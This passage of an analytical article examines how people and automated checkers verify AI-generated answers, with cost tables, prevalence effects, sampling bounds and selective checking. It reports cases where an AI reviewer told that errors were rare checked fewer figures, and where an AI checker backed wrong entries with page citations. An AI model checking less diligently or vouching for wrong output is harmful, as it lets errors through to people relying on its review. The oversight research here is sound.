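Compared with the whole article, an explanation saved 20.4 seconds per answer but let through about 0.1 more errors per answer. Ignoring false rejections, it therefore saves time overall only if an error takes less than about 3.4 minutes to put right. Lijo does the same calculation for an experiment in which consultants did a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but only 60.0% got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without GPT-4. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right, which seems optimistic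 for advice to a client.

The CSIRO totals are based only on times for correct verdicts. Explanations could rank much higher if they came from a model that had looked for errors instead of justifying every answer.

### When only 3% of answers are wrong

Many models make far fewer errors than that. Here is the same calculation with 30 wrong answers in 1,000, assuming people spend as long on each answer and catch and reject the same shares as before.

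| 1,000 answers, 30 wrong | Whole article | Retrieved passages | Written explanation | No check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | 8 | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| False rejections | 89 | 154 | 19 | 0 |
| Total cost if *M* is 10 minutes | 21.4 h | 23.0 h | 11.6 h | 5.0 h |
| Total cost if *M* is 1 hour | 28.0 h | 27.8 h | 26.5 h | 30.0 h |
| Total cost if *M* is 10 hours | 99 h | 80 h | 187 h | 300 h |

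False rejections now far outnumber missed errors when people have the article or the passages. With the passages, people reject about 27 right answers for every error they miss. Even with the whole article, four out of five rejections are mistaken, so whoever receives the rejected answers will spend most of their time redoing answers that were already right.

Each missed error also has to cause much more later work before checking is worthwhile. If a missed error causes less than about 43 minutes of work, not checking takes the least total time. Checking with explanations takes the least time between there and about 67 minutes, and checking with passages does above that. A wrong figure that ends up in a conservation plan could plausibly cause an hour of later work.

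### Do people still notice errors when they are rare?

The second table assumes that people check in the same way whether 30% or 3% of the answers are wrong. But research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied this problem, which arises in screening luggage for knives and mammograms for tumours because nearly every image is harmless. Their participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

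*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. They therefore missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. The true size of this shift in willingness may be smaller than the average, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

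The signal detection formula shows how this could change the 3% table. If people with the whole article are just as able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but reject answers less readily, they might catch 50% of the errors instead of 74%. Their false rejections would then fall from about 9% of right answers to 2.5%. In 1,000 answers, they would miss 15 errors instead of eight, but reject 24 right answers instead of 89. If each false rejection takes five minutes, they would lose less time overall as long as a missed error loses less than about 46 minutes. The false rejections in the table are therefore probably too high, and the missed errors too low.

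The effect may be weaker for people checking documents than for people in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every image whether they were right, which kept reminding them how rare the targets were. People checking a table seldom get that feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even started to count more things as targets when real ones became rare.

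The closest test with AI output also used pictures. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people whether an image contained a perfect T among shapes that resembled an L. A simulated AI drew a box around the shape it supposedly identified as a T. The researchers set its accuracy at six levels between 50% and 95% and analysed results from 208 people.

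Some errors were very easy to check because the box surrounded an L and people only had to look inside it. People caught nearly all of these when the AI was right half the time, but significantly fewer when it was right 95% of the time. However, each person in the 95% group saw only two such errors, and in a follow-up with 587 people and AI accuracies from 70% to 90%, the decline was too small to rule out chance. People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy also seemed to matter. Among those whose AI was right half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the trials where it was wrong, compared with 85% for people who estimated it correctly.

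Adding a second or third checker may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, both in individual labellers and in their combined verdicts. Combining more verdicts usually reduced misses, but not in one condition where 10% of items were targets. The typical person there missed more than half of the targets, so the combined verdict tended to miss them too.

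Checking less when errors are rare can also be a sensible choice. In Lijo's model, a person searches a draft for an error at a steady rate and stops when further searching costs more than it is likely to save. Checking then pays only if

error rate > average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it now)

If an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and loses 600 minutes if it gets through, the limit is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. When the model's error rate is above that limit, a better model saves time for a person who knows the rate, but they still let the same share of errors through. Someone who thinks the model errs a tenth as often as it does finishes sooner but, if they check at all, misses ten times as many errors as someone who knows the true rate.

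### Checking a sample

Deciding whether to check everything requires an estimate of the error rate, usually from a random sample. Even if a person checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds nothing wrong, the rest could still contain errors.

Let *e* be the error rate and *d* the detection rate, as before. The checker finds an error in a randomly chosen answer with probability *e* × *d*, because the answer has to be wrong and the checker has to notice. The probability of finding nothing in *n* independent answers is

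(1 − *e* × *d*)ⁿ

For a bound with 95% confidence, we look for the error rate at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *e* gives

*e* = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) ÷ *d*

For 300 answers, the part in brackets is 0.0099. If the checker catches every error, *d* is 1, and finding no errors in the sample means the error rate is at most about 1%. If the checker catches 40% of errors, as the explanation group did, *d* is 0.4, and the same result only shows that the rate is at most about 2.5%.

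We can also use CSIRO's detection rates and times to calculate how many clean answers are needed to bound the error rate at 1%.

| | Whole article | Retrieved passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Clean answers needed | 404 | 369 | 748 |
| Time | 5.1 h | 3.4 h | 5.3 h |
| Right answers rejected along the way | 37 | 59 | 14 |

Explanations save no time here, because the sample has to be nearly twice as large. Somebody also has to recheck every rejected answer before the sample can count as clean.

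The detection rate is usually unknown, but a team can estimate it by planting errors in the sample and counting how many the checker finds. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, 639 people caught an average of 54% of the 12 errors planted in AI-assisted writing. If real errors are subtler than the planted ones, checkers will catch a smaller share of them, and the bound on the error rate will be too low.

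Planting errors also makes errors less rare, which may counteract the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* studies this remedy in visual search and calls the effect stubborn. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), however, found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that misses of rare targets could be reduced quite easily by letting people correct themselves. Letting checkers go back and change a tick takes very little time, so it's worth doing in any case.

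Medical researchers already use sampling to decide whether to trust AI extraction. The *Protocol for a core outcome set for pharmacological treatments in hospitalised patients* has people verify at least 200 randomly chosen items, or 10% of the total if that is more. The researchers accept the extraction if the upper end of the confidence interval for the discrepancy rate is no higher than 8%. If the rate stays above 5% after larger samples and changes to the tool, they check everything else by hand. If reviewers catch 74% of errors, an 8% limit on the errors they find would correspond to a true error rate of about 11%.

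The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Lijo had an AI model write 140 short financial briefs, and a program that checked them against the correct figures found no errors, which gives an upper bound of 2.1% on the error rate. But Lijo points out that the briefs came from only 20 sets of company documents. If errors tended to affect every brief from the same set, there would be only 20 independent cases, and the bound would be about 14%.

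### Letting a program choose what to check

Checking a sample measures the error rate but leaves most of the errors in place. Selective checking is meant to find them by sending people the answers most likely to be wrong. Many people already do something like this using their own judgement. Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* verified 70% of AI-drafted content on average. The survey doesn't show whether they skipped the safe parts or were careless.

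A program can make the choice instead, based on the model's stated confidence or on a separate automated check. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of errors in AI papers, an AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Suppose the program flags the same share of wrong answers, and also 10% of right answers, which is an invented figure. If 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 115, and 18 of these are wrong.

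A person can check the 115 flagged answers against the whole article in about an hour and a half, compared with 12.7 hours for all 1,000. At CSIRO's rates, they miss about five of the 18 errors in that group and reject nine right answers. Another 12 errors were never flagged, so 17 get through, compared with eight after a full check. If each false rejection again wastes five minutes, this approach takes less time overall than every option in the 3% table, as long as each missed error wastes between ten minutes and about 1.8 hours. People may also stay more alert, since about 16% of the answers they see are wrong instead of 3%.

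Few studies directly measure both the time people spend checking and the errors they miss. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) recorded the effort of 42 professional editors correcting machine translations, and had people assess the quality of the results. Some editors saw highlights on words that a program had flagged as doubtful. How much the highlights helped depended on the subject, the language and the editor's speed. Highlights made by people led to only modestly different results from automated ones, so more accurate highlights may not improve the final text much.

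A large saving can also look easier to achieve than it is. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) assessed about 7,000 automated checks on 200 applications and concluded that 76% needed no human intervention. That figure includes both checks that turned out to be correct and mistakes a reviewer would spot at once. It is the share of checks people could have skipped if they had already known which ones were fine.

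### The errors nobody sees

In selective checking, a person never sees the errors the program fails to flag. Checking the flagged answers doesn't show how many errors were missed, so the system may appear to work well while missing most of them.

Automated checkers miss errors, including simple ones. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put deliberate mistakes into a table of facts from ten publications and asked a model to check it. The model found one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed all 40 cells that the researchers had filled by swapping rows or columns, and even cited page numbers to support them. The model's own confidence isn't a safe guide either. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, a model marked 91% of its roughly 887,000 judgements as high-confidence, and 92% of those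 were correct. Accepting all the high-confidence judgements would let through about 64,000 wrong ones.

An AI checker can also check less when it is told that errors are rare. Lijo told an AI reviewer that 3% of the drafts contained a wrong figure, when the true rate was 30%. Compared with when it was told the true rate, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft, and the share of briefs that went out with an error rose from zero to 22.5%. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure.

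The best reply is to have people check a random sample of the unflagged answers too. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) did this with data from clinical trial protocols. Two experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence scores and agreed with the model on 35. They also reviewed a random 24 of the other items and agreed with the model on all of them. This is the right design, but the sample is too small to show that the unflagged items were any safer. By the formula above, 24 items without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 12%, even if the experts missed nothing, and that is about the same as the 12.5% they found among the low-confidence items.

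A sample of 300 would be more convincing and would take 3.8 hours to check at the speed of CSIRO's whole-article readers. That is more than twice the time spent on the flagged answers in a batch of 1,000. In a batch of 100,000, the flagged answers would take about 146 hours, so the sample would add less than 3% to the checking time.

People can also continue ordinary reviews alongside the AI's flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target for payment errors if people reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if ordinary reviews continued as well. When it flagged all the errors it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27. Under the simulation's assumptions, continuing ordinary reviews therefore brought more jurisdictions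 to their target than perfecting the flags did.

Several different checkers will also flag more errors than one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The study didn't count false alarms, and each extra system probably adds some for people to check. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Having people check a random sample may not expose these either, because people overlook omissions too.
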